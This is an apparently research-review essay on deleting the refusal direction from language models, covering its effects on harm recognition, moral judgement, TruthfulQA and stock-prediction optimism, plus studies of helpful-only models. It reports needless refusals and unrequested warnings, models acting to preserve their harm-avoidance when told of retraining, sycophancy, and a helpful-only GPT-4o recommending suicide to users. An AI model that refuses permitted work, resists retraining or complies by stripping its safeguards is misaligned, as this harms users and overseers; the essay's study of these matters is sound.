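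If that is right, deleting a refusal direction could make a model more likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. The overlap may be smaller for everyday questions, because the matched sets cover sensitive topics such as personal data and forged documents. A request for a fictional person's phone number could look like both an invasion of privacy and an unanswerable question. Joad and colleagues' results are also somewhat reassuring, since removing the safety direction left most refusals of impossible and unanswerable requests intact. But they tested requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities, which are easier to recognise than a plausible question about someone who doesn't exist.

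## Whether a model without refusals still recognises harm

An edited model that explains lock-picking to a burglar may no longer recognise that burglary is harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Exam scores can't show which is happening. Researchers have tried to find out by examining models' activations and asking edited models for moral judgements.

### Recognition, aversion and refusal

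A model recognises harm if its internal activity differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests and it can use that difference to judge them. It has an aversion to harm if this recognition steers it away from causing harm in whatever way the situation allows, whereas refusal is only the act of declining.

A model can show an aversion to harm without refusing, for example by answering a question about cleaning products but warning against mixing bleach with acid. Another model might agree that a phishing email would hurt its victims and then write one on request. This second model recognises harm without refusing, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it ever had an aversion to harm.

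### Where harmfulness and refusal appear in a prompt

Chat software adds a few special markers after a user's message to show that the user's turn is over and the reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the end of the message, when the model has processed the whole request but not the markers, with activations at the end of the markers. They used chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

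They chose these positions because leaving out the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form partly as the model processes the markers.

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so typical examples can't show whether an activation reflects the harm or the refusal. The researchers used the models' mistakes instead. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then gave any new activation h a score:

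s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, s is 0.2, and the request counts as closer to the refused harmful requests. A negative s means it counts as closer to the accepted harmless ones.

The mistakes were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. At the end of the message, the answered harmful requests had positive scores on average and the refused harmless ones negative scores, so the activations grouped requests by harm. At the end of the markers, the pattern reversed and the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2, strong signs of refusal appeared only in the later layers.

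### The reply inversion task

To test whether these patterns in a model's activations affect its behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the message and a refusal direction from those at the end of the markers that follow it. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they overlapped only slightly.

Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. This result alone could mean that the harmfulness direction was a second refusal direction, so the researchers designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers.

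They followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Models typically use "No" to refuse and "Certainly" to comply, so a vector that only encourages refusal should produce "No", while one that makes a request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly".

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in the other two models.

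The request, the question and the model's parameters all stayed the same, so the added vector must have caused the change in the answer. The opposite effects also show that the two vectors are not interchangeable.

Such questions may be less reliable on edited models. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction from *harmless* requests, the model also tended to answer "Certainly". The refusal direction apparently includes a simple leaning towards "No". A model without that direction might agree that a request is harmful because it has become more inclined to say yes, and a tester could mistake this for evidence that it still recognises harm.

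When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task on newer models, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B it first reversed 23%, but in a stricter test that matched the strength of the vectors and included random directions, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". The causal result is therefore well supported for Qwen but doubtful for the newer Llama. *HARC* reports that harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers across five model families, but a difference in direction doesn't show that a model uses the two differently.

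### When models answer harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues also averaged the end-of-message score over all layers and labelled a request harmful if the average was positive. They tested this detector on requests the models had handled wrongly, including jailbreaks that surround a harmful request with persuasive arguments.

| Model | Refused harmless requests labelled harmless | Accepted harmful requests labelled harmful | Successful persuasion jailbreaks labelled harmful |
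|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% | 75.0% |

The first column suggests that most needless refusals happen even though the model represents the request as harmless. The second column only partly supports the idea that models recognise harm and answer anyway. Llama-2 fits that description well, but the other two models represented as harmless more than 40% of the harmful requests they accepted. They may have answered these requests because they didn't recognise the harm, or because they and the people who built the test have different standards for what counts as harmful. Persuasion often changed both how the model represented the request and whether it refused.

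The researchers' closest test of a model without refusals was to train models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. However, the researchers report similar results for the models' representation of refusal. If that representation also hardly changed while the models stopped refusing, these measurements may miss some of what the training changed.

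A model that recognises harm might still comply because it is too eager to please. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested a version of this idea by reducing how much sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) three Qwen3.5 models learned from sycophantic examples. The largest model was 62% less sycophantic than after ordinary training on the same examples, but its refusals of direct harmful requests were only 2.1% higher. The effect was larger when users pressed the model to comply. In that setting, the change restored about 95% of the refusals lost through ordinary sycophantic training. Eagerness to please may therefore matter mostly under pressure. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised the harm, so they caution that "it knows but wants to please" remains a hypothesis.

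### Moral judgement after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson tested edited models more directly. He used the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced to delete the refusal direction from three models, and asked each model to judge 48 moral scenarios before and after the edit.

| Model | Refused harmful requests, before → after | Judged scenarios correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
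| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing entirely but judged the scenarios about as well as before. OLMo judged two more correctly and Qwen three fewer, both changes within the range that Reblitz-Richardson saw after deleting random directions.

Llama judged seven fewer scenarios correctly and still refused almost half of the harmful requests. Deleting random directions of the same strength left its accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, accuracy had already fallen by about 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%, so Llama's moral judgement began to decline before its refusals did.

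To see why the models differed, he took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one to the other. He then copied only the part that represents moral content and measured how much of the effect on refusal and moral judgement remained. In OLMo, copying only 16 moral directions preserved 66% of the effect on judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal. In a similar test on Llama, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much of the same moral information as its judgements, which would explain why deleting one damages the other. The contrast between the models is uncertain, though, because OLMo's gap could be due to chance with only 42 pairs.

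Llama still contained moral information after the edit. A simple classifier trained on the edited model's activations could identify moral content perfectly, as it could in the other two models. But the edited Llama made worse use of this information, and checking only its activations would have missed the damage to its moral recognition.

These results support the entangled view for Llama and count against it for OLMo and Qwen. They come from only 48 scenarios and from models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Judging a story about someone else is also easier to separate from refusal than judging a request that the model has to answer.

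### Harm or only a harmful topic?

A probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, may detect alarming subjects and phrasing without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from innocent requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used to train them, but often failed on requests from other datasets. In Llama-3.1 8B, a probe that scored 99.4% on familiar data identified only 7.5% of the harmful requests in another dataset.

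The researchers then rewrote malicious requests to make them harmless without changing the sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make one. A probe on Llama-3.1 8B classified 99.5% of the original requests correctly but only 20.6% of the harmless versions, so it still flagged about four in five as malicious. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding questions. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, without using a language model's activations.

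This criticism applies only partly to Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues mainly read the last layer at the end of the prompt, while Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score uses every layer at the end of the user's message. The score also classed most of the needlessly refused XSTest questions as harmless. But the harmless examples used to build the score included other XSTest questions, which made this test easier, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request.

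The reply inversion task provides stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the direction affects the model's answers. But the direction might still represent dangerous topics rather than harmfulness, since adding a vector for "dangerous topic" could also make a model answer that a request might cause harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. They take this as a sign of finer understanding, but a representation of topics would vary in the same way.

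Comparing requests on the same topic is a better control. Reblitz-Richardson calculated his harmfulness direction from closely matched pairs, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. A direction from such pairs can't depend only on the subject, although it could still depend on revealing words like "embezzle". A more demanding test would use pairs without such words, where only the user's stated purpose differs.

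### The comparison with sociopaths

In September 2026, Abliteration.ai began selling access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared such models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. The comparison suggests a model that can tell right from wrong but is not restrained by the difference.

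The edited OLMo and Qwen models kept their moral judgement but answered every harmful request in the test. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a similar split between judging and acting in people. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses one explanation, that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it.

The evidence on whether psychopathy affects people's moral judgement is mixed. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy affects some judgements about harming others, and argues that standard dilemmas miss this because people can solve them by abstract reasoning. *Psychopaths and blame* criticises an experiment that asked offenders to separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention and told them that half the items belonged in each category.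 Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. An intelligent person can learn how others use moral words without sharing their concern. A language model learns from an enormous amount of such usage, so its good answers about moral scenarios are even weaker evidence that it has any concern about harm.

The comparison also implies that the edit removed a conscience, but the original model's ability to recognise harm doesn't show that it had one. Reblitz-Richardson found that the unedited OLMo complied with borderline requests with probability 0.77 when it understood the moral content and 0.73 when it didn't. If understanding made so little difference, the model had little restraint based on moral understanding for the edit to remove.

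Assistants can also refuse when their own reasoning gives them grounds to help. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority, or that allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed the reasons against the rule, but generally declined anyway. Some of these refusals may reflect real caution, because a model can recognise that a rule is unjust and still judge it unsafe to help someone break it, but the rest look more like habit.

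In other models, refusal seems to follow from a judgement about harm. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a request was harmful into the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the model refused all seven harmless requests he tried. Inserting the opposite argument made it comply with six of ten harmful requests. Some harmlessness-trained models have also acted to preserve their avoidance of harm when told they would be retrained as helpful-only, which suggests that this avoidance is more than a reflex. Those models could still refuse, so their behaviour doesn't show whether an aversion to harm would survive deletion of the refusal direction.

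## What else changes when refusals are deleted

An edited model can keep its exam scores, and sometimes its moral judgement, but still change in ways that matter to users. Researchers have found that some edited models repeat more falsehoods, and that some lean a different way on questions the evidence doesn't settle. It is less clear whether the loss of refusal causes these changes or whether the edit disturbed something else.

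### A consistent loss on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the only standard test on which edited models reliably do worse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, to test whether models repeat misconceptions learned from human writing.

Arditi and colleagues found lower scores in all 13 of their edited models. The losses averaged about 3.2 points, ranging from 1.0 to 3.5 in the largest model of each family and reaching 5.9 in a smaller one. The losses are small, but if the edit had only added noise, about half of the models should have improved.

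Later studies found larger losses. When Wuhrmann and colleagues edited Llama 3.3 70B for *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, its score fell 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4. Wollschläger and colleagues deleted the usual refusal direction in seven models and recorded losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points.

The loss does not reliably shrink as models get larger. It did within each of the five families in the 2024 study, but in the Qwen 2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the loss grew from 3.0 points at 3 billion parameters to 7.5 at 14 billion.

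Part of the loss comes from imprecise editing. Wollschläger and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for a refusal direction, penalising directions whose deletion changed the model's replies to harmless instructions. The TruthfulQA loss was 40% smaller on average when they deleted the direction found this way, though every model still lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points. The penalty covered only about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply and did not specifically protect answers about misconceptions, so a better search might remove the rest of the loss.

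Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TruthfulQA scores also fell after researchers trained a model's safeguards away. This makes it less likely that the loss is purely a side effect of the geometry of deleting a direction, although training on harmful answers can teach a model other things too.

### Whether the models became less honest

Arditi and colleagues suggest that a model without refusals answers some of the questions differently because they concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

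Their own example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. The question was why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The edited model conceded that there was no definitive proof, but listed reasons why governments might not acknowledge "the truth", such as fear of panic. The original model had corrected a false premise, not refused to answer, and the edited model mostly went along with that premise. The edited model's answer would leave a user worse informed, even if the topic is close to ones that models refuse.

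Edited models don't always go along with such premises. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it answered that there was none and explained how we know the Earth is round. One way to test the innocent explanation is to compare the drop in score on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes with the drop on questions about ordinary topics, such as cracking one's knuckles. If scores didn't drop on the ordinary topics, the problem would be confined to sensitive ones.

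The scoring method rules out one version of the explanation. When a model writes its own answers, Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect truthfulness score, which deleting its refusals could only lower. But Arditi and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The tester calculates how likely the model would be to produce each of several reference answers:

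score = total likelihood of the true answers / total likelihood of all the reference answers

Suppose the two true answers have likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01, and the two false ones 0.02 and 0.04. The score is the true answers' share of the total, 0.04/0.10, or 40%. If an inclination to refuse made all four answers half as likely, the score would still be 40%. A general inclination to refuse therefore can't have raised the original models' scores.

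Deleting the refusal direction might lower a model's TruthfulQA score by making it less likely to deny things in general, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction seems to include a simple leaning towards "No". The misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests are usually assertions, so the true answer is often a denial, such as "There are no rules that all artificial intelligences currently follow". Of the eight sample questions that Lin and colleagues print with reference answers, five have a true answer phrased as a denial. A version of the test in which half of the true answers were affirmative would show how much this affects the score.

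TruthfulQA also measures truth, which is only part of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by testing a model on the same proposition with one prompt that elicits its belief and another that pressures it to lie. The model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement matches its belief. Larger models are more accurate but not more honest by these definitions. An edited model could score lower on TruthfulQA because it represents the facts less well, or because it represents them as well as before but its answers don't match them.

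Running MASK on edited models would be more informative, but the results would need careful interpretation because the benchmark does not count evasion under pressure as a lie. If the original model declines to answer under pressure and the edited model can't, some of those evasions may become lies. The edited model would then score as less honest because it had lost a way to avoid the question. To account for this, a tester would have to compare the two models on the items where the original gave a definite answer.

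TruthfulQA isn't a good test of whether models make things up, either. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) argues that a wrong answer to an ordinary trivia question is probably invented, while a wrong answer on TruthfulQA may be a false belief the model learned. Invention is the bigger worry here, because Son and colleagues found a large overlap between the directions for safety refusals and for "I don't know". Trivia questions about people who don't exist would test directly whether models invent answers.

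Other criticisms of the benchmark matter less for this comparison. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether truthfulness tests merely track general ability. In the edited models, general ability hardly changed while TruthfulQA scores fell, so ability can't explain the loss. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. But the original and edited models are scored against the same answers, so these errors would produce a consistent drop only if they favoured the original model.

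### An edited model for a court

Wuhrmann and colleagues deleted refusals to make language models more useful to staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, who use them on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add a warning nobody asked for. A court employee could take such a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the case.

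To measure this, the researchers took 100 of the most disturbing passages from published rulings and produced each in German, French, Italian and English. They combined the passages with different instructions to make 5,200 prompts. Llama 3.3 refused 6.8% of the prompts on average. After the edit it refused none, and its translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

Outside the court's work, the edit had little over-refusal to remove, since the original model refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, and it nearly quadrupled compliance with harmful requests. That increase may be acceptable for a model that stays behind the court's access controls, because the court presumably doesn't need protection from harmful requests by its own clerks. The 7.1-point drop on TruthfulQA is arguably more relevant, since the court needs its summaries to be true.

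The edit may have made the model's summaries more faithful, though. A language model used to grade them flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for softening or leaving out explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's. The researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence that the edited model kept. Omitting such details, for example what the defendant did in a rape case, makes a summary misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

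The exact figures are uncertain, because three judges agreed only moderately on what counts as softening and the reported rates come from just one of them. The two models' summaries also differed in length, and a longer summary has room for more detail. The result still usefully balances the TruthfulQA results, because it shows that a habit of avoiding unpleasant content can conflict with honesty. Removing the habit could improve one kind of honesty while damaging another.

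The edit eliminated refusals, but the share of replies with a disclaimer about sensitive content fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. If refusals and disclaimers had depended entirely on the same direction, the edit should have removed both. Some cautious behaviour survived, as the behaviour-only view predicts. The remaining disclaimers served no purpose in this setting, and they don't prove that the model had an aversion to harm, since a disclaimer can be as much of a reflex as a refusal.

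### 21,600 stock calls

The court's prompts were close to the topics that models refuse. Fafuła wanted a task with no connection to refusal, so he used a simulated investment fund that he runs for the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Language models write briefs about a company and debate its prospects, and another model, acting as research director, predicts whether the share price will rise or fall over the coming week.

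Fafuła kept the briefs and debates the same and changed only the model that made the final call. He compared Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion) with edited versions published by huihui-ai, a prolific uploader. Each of the four models made 5,400 calls, five a week on each of 60 companies for 18 weeks. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

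Fafuła chose this task because predicting a week's movement is close to guessing. None of the models showed any skill at it. If no model can predict the answer, a consistent difference between two models reflects directional bias rather than ability.

The model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and write a "confession", a sentence arguing against its own decision. Fafuła preregistered three hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards and present it as a prediction. The data clearly supported only one of them.

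| Edited model compared with original | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Calls with confidence of 0.45 or less | 0.00 points | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory, because the word list came late |
| Words of concession per 100 words of confession | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
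| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Average confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Calls with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

The optimism result is solid for this task. With Gemma, a net of roughly one call in eight switched from "fall" to "rise" on identical evidence. All the calls in a week share the same market news, so Fafuła treated the 18 weeks, rather than the thousands of calls, as independent observations. The 95% confidence intervals were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen.

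The market's 15.4% rise over the period doesn't explain the gap, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The edited models were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

The hypothesis about low confidence failed because hardly any model ever gave a confidence of 0.45 or less. The hypothesis about words of doubt was supposed to use a word list fixed before the experiment, but Fafuła only created the list afterwards, so he reports the result as exploratory. The result depends on which words are counted. Both edited models used fewer words like "risk" and "uncertainty" and more like "although" and "despite". If both kinds count as doubt, the edited Gemma expressed slightly more doubt than the original, while the edited Qwen still expressed less.

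Fafuła was most surprised that the two models' confidence shifted in opposite directions. He takes this as evidence against a general loss of inhibition, which should have shifted both the same way. His argument depends heavily on Gemma, whose average confidence fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The share of Gemma's calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. It is safer to conclude that Qwen became more confident and Gemma did not.

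The confirmed result also fits the explanation that Fafuła rejects. Both models became more optimistic and wrote longer confessions. One might expect this if the edit removed a general reserve that training had given them, since such reserve could affect even tasks that don't provoke refusals. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism could be part of a broader shift towards positive or agreeable answers, and only a test outside finance could show whether it is.

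The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their behavior. When Fafuła repeated the same decision, each of the four models gave the same answer 91% to 95% of the time. The edited Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's, but its answers were no more likely to change.

### Faults that came with the downloads

In Fafuła's pilot study, the edited model stopped giving low-confidence answers, and he nearly reported this. But the two models had gone through different quantisers, programs that shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and one had other patches too. When he repeated the comparison with full-precision models, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. The pilot models also changed their answers in 45% of repeated decisions, compared with 5% to 9% for the full-precision models.

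The second fault was harder to spot. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges the instructions and the user's message into the format the model expects. This template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and replaced the line breaks with codes, but the model still produced sensible-looking answers. Fafuła noticed the problem by checking the exact text and number of tokens that reached each model. He threw away the whole run and collected the data again with the original template.

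Both faults would have looked like effects of deleting refusals. A downloaded edited model may differ from the official version in its template, settings and numerical precision as well as in the edit. Comparing the two may still give a reliable result for refusal rates, because the effect is so large, but it may not for small changes in tone, confidence or optimism.

Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own edited models, so a faulty template can't explain their TruthfulQA results. Wuhrmann and colleagues also made their own edit for the main comparison, but their figure of 82.5% compliance with harmful requests comes from an edited model that someone else published. Differences in packaging could have contributed to that figure.

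Fafuła concludes that such faults are the rule in research on community-modified models. Two faults in one project are too few to establish that, and his Qwen pair had none. They still justify the easy checks he recommends, which are comparing the files and confirming that both models receive exactly the same text.

### Whether any edit would have done the same

Fafuła compared each edited model only with its original, not with a version with a random direction removed. So even with clean files, the comparison doesn't show that removing the refusal direction specifically caused the change in optimism.

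For a fair comparison, the random edit should disturb the model about as much as the real one. A random direction usually carries little of a model's activity, so deleting it may do almost nothing. Matching their effects would be difficult here because huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a random-direction control to study a behaviour other than refusal, which it calls derailing. In two samples of 50 replies, derailing occurred 21 and 23 times. Deleting the direction associated with it reduced these counts to 9 and 5. Deleting a random direction of equal length changed the wording of 42 and 44 replies, but derailing still occurred 19 and 23 times.

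A random edit can thus change most of what a model says without changing the behaviour being studied. The changes in wording are therefore the least secure of Fafuła's findings, because almost any edit will alter some words. To explain his results, though, a random edit would have to push both models towards longer confessions and fewer words of uncertainty. The shift in optimism is less likely to be an accident, but confirming that would require running the control on the stock task.

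One off-target effect of deleting refusals has held up against a random control. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 10.8% of trials with an added concept and 0% of trials without one. After the researchers deleted its refusal direction, these rates rose to 63.8% and 7.3%.

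Four other models improved too, and peak gains across all five ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points with false alarms subtracted. A random direction of the same size mostly gave no such benefit. The edit was specific to refusal, but it affected a task unrelated to harm.

The researchers attribute this to training that teaches assistants to deny having thoughts or internal states, a denial that deleting the refusal direction weakens. When they instead trained models on examples that affirmed having internal states, without deleting anything, detection also rose substantially. If they are right, the original model already had some information about the added concept but had learned not to report it. Deleting the direction would then have released that information, an explanation Fafuła rules out for the stock calls, and arguably made the model more honest about itself.

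The edited Gemma made many more correct detections and a few false ones, but it may not have become any better at noticing the added concept. If a smoke alarm misses most fires and never goes off by mistake, lowering its threshold would make it catch most fires and sometimes go off for burnt toast, without improving its sensor.

A lower threshold for saying yes might also explain some of the other changes. It would make a model less likely to reject a false premise about UFOs, and could make a model in the role of research director more willing to back a share. This remains speculation, because no single experiment has measured all these effects in the same edited model, and choosing between "rise" and "fall" differs from choosing between "yes" and "no". If it is correct, the side effects partly share a cause. Testers could check this by reversing some questions so that the cautious or truthful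 answer is yes.

### Whether training for the other values adds truthfulness

Deleting refusals may make models less truthful, but so can training them to be helpful and harmless. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. This appears to be a relative figure, like the others they report, so a model that had answered 40% of the questions correctly would have dropped to about 30%.

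Most of the damage occurred in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate the responses that raters had preferred. In the later stage they learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, by one of two standard methods. A likely cause is the poor quality of the preferred responses, since a model that imitates replies that sound cooperative but don't answer the question learns to do the same. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone asks what the best-selling candy in the United States is. The preferred reply suggests that the user might be more interested in a type of product and remarks that there is a lot of candy.

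The same training appeared to improve the models' ethics. Li and colleagues described 983 immoral actions and asked the models whether each was against human morality. Before training, the models wrongly answered no 56.8% of the time on average. After training, they did so 38.3% of the time with one method and 40.3% with the other.

Yet the models also agreed with biased statements about stereotypes much more often, with agreement rising from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, since training on the helpfulness data may encourage a model to agree with whatever a user claims.

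Sycophancy could account for part of the ethical improvement as well. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer, while in the stereotype test "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would improve on the first test and get worse on the second, which is what happened. Including harmless actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

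The study therefore gives little support to the idea that training a model to be helpful and harmless also makes it truthful. It doesn't show that harmlessness training in particular makes models less truthful, because every model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Comparing models trained on each kind alone, as Bai and colleagues did with reward models, would separate the effects.

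The study also differs from the deletion experiments in its models and training data. Li and colleagues trained small models that were not yet assistants on old and rather poor data. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from finished assistants, whose developers had trained them on different data and in some cases for accuracy too. Those assistants may have learned to correct misconceptions and to refuse dangerous requests at the same stage of training, which could have linked the two behaviors even if neither value depends on the other in general. The lower scores after deletion would then reflect how those particular assistants learned to be truthful.

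## How helpful-only models behave on ordinary requests

Most users want nothing harmful from an assistant, and the three views differ on whether these users would notice if a developer left out harmlessness training. Helpful-only models are better evidence on this question than models with a deleted refusal direction, because no one has edited their activations.

### The assistants of 2022

Bai and colleagues found that helpful-only assistants were easier to provoke into harm. They also used crowdworkers' choices to give each assistant two Elo ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The assistants trained for both were still very helpful. The researchers also hired professional writers to play the part of a good assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant, which was trained for both, to the writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned that this might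 not hold for real tasks.

Harmlessness training had therefore left the assistant useful for ordinary work, despite its evasiveness. These ratings are weaker evidence on whether an assistant without that training treats ordinary users worse. The harmlessness ratings came from people trying to provoke the model. In the helpfulness conversations, an assistant would have lost most comparisons if it often insulted users, but one insult in 200 replies would barely have affected its results.

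### A few hundred safety examples

Researchers can also add a small amount of safety training to a helpful-only model. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA and Falcon models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added, most of which paired a harmful instruction with a refusal.

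The main results are for the smaller LLaMA. Without safety examples, it responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made it substantially safer. With 2,000 examples, its scores on three standard tests still changed by less than half a point, but it was needlessly cautious in more than half of its replies to safe questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

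A few hundred examples are probably too few to teach a model what harm is, so LLaMA must have known much of that already. Another of the team's tests supports this. Even without safety examples, the model generally gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of an offensive claim, such as that violence against women is a migrants' issue. It tended to comply when told to write a reason for such a claim. However, saying no to an offensive question doesn't require much moral understanding, and LLaMA may have picked up some habits from the commercial model that wrote Alpaca's answers.

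Some of the test prompts were closer to ordinary requests. They asked the model to explain why a dangerous idea was sensible, such as reducing pollution by pushing a potato into a car's exhaust pipe. Someone who asks this may be misinformed rather than malicious, and a model that goes along with it is neither helpful nor honest. Models trained on more safety examples went along less often. Here harmlessness training also supported helpfulness and honesty, although the researchers counted any reply that opened with "No" or "I am sorry" as not going along, so a bare refusal scored the same as a correction.

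Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model whose training data apparently included some safe replies. It responded unsafely to 24 of 50 malicious instructions. It often warned that an act might be illegal and then suggested how to do it, so a model can learn to give warnings without learning to refuse.

### OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give a much more detailed account of how a helpful-only model treated people who asked innocent questions. OpenAI used the model, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, for internal evaluations and had rewarded it for answering every query, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions.

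The researchers tested this model on 44 prompts, few of which were harmful requests. Ten were about health, such as a request for help with a hangover, and four came from vulnerable users, one of whom thought she was pregnant and had lost touch with the father. Others were questions about how to make money quickly, whether it was all right to go scuba diving without training, or what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second model graded the replies and marked as misaligned any that showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

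The grader marked 7% of the helpful-only model's replies as misaligned. In about half of these, a user asked how to handle a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the others were lists of insults that the user hadn't asked for, or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

The average may understate the danger to some users. If all the suicide recommendations went to the four vulnerable users, more than a third of the model's replies to them recommended suicide. But 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use, because the prompts came from earlier misalignment research and covered topics that might elicit misaligned replies.

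OpenAI had been using the model for evaluations but had not previously known about this behaviour. A developer can evidently run capability tests on a helpful-only model without noticing how it treats a distressed user.

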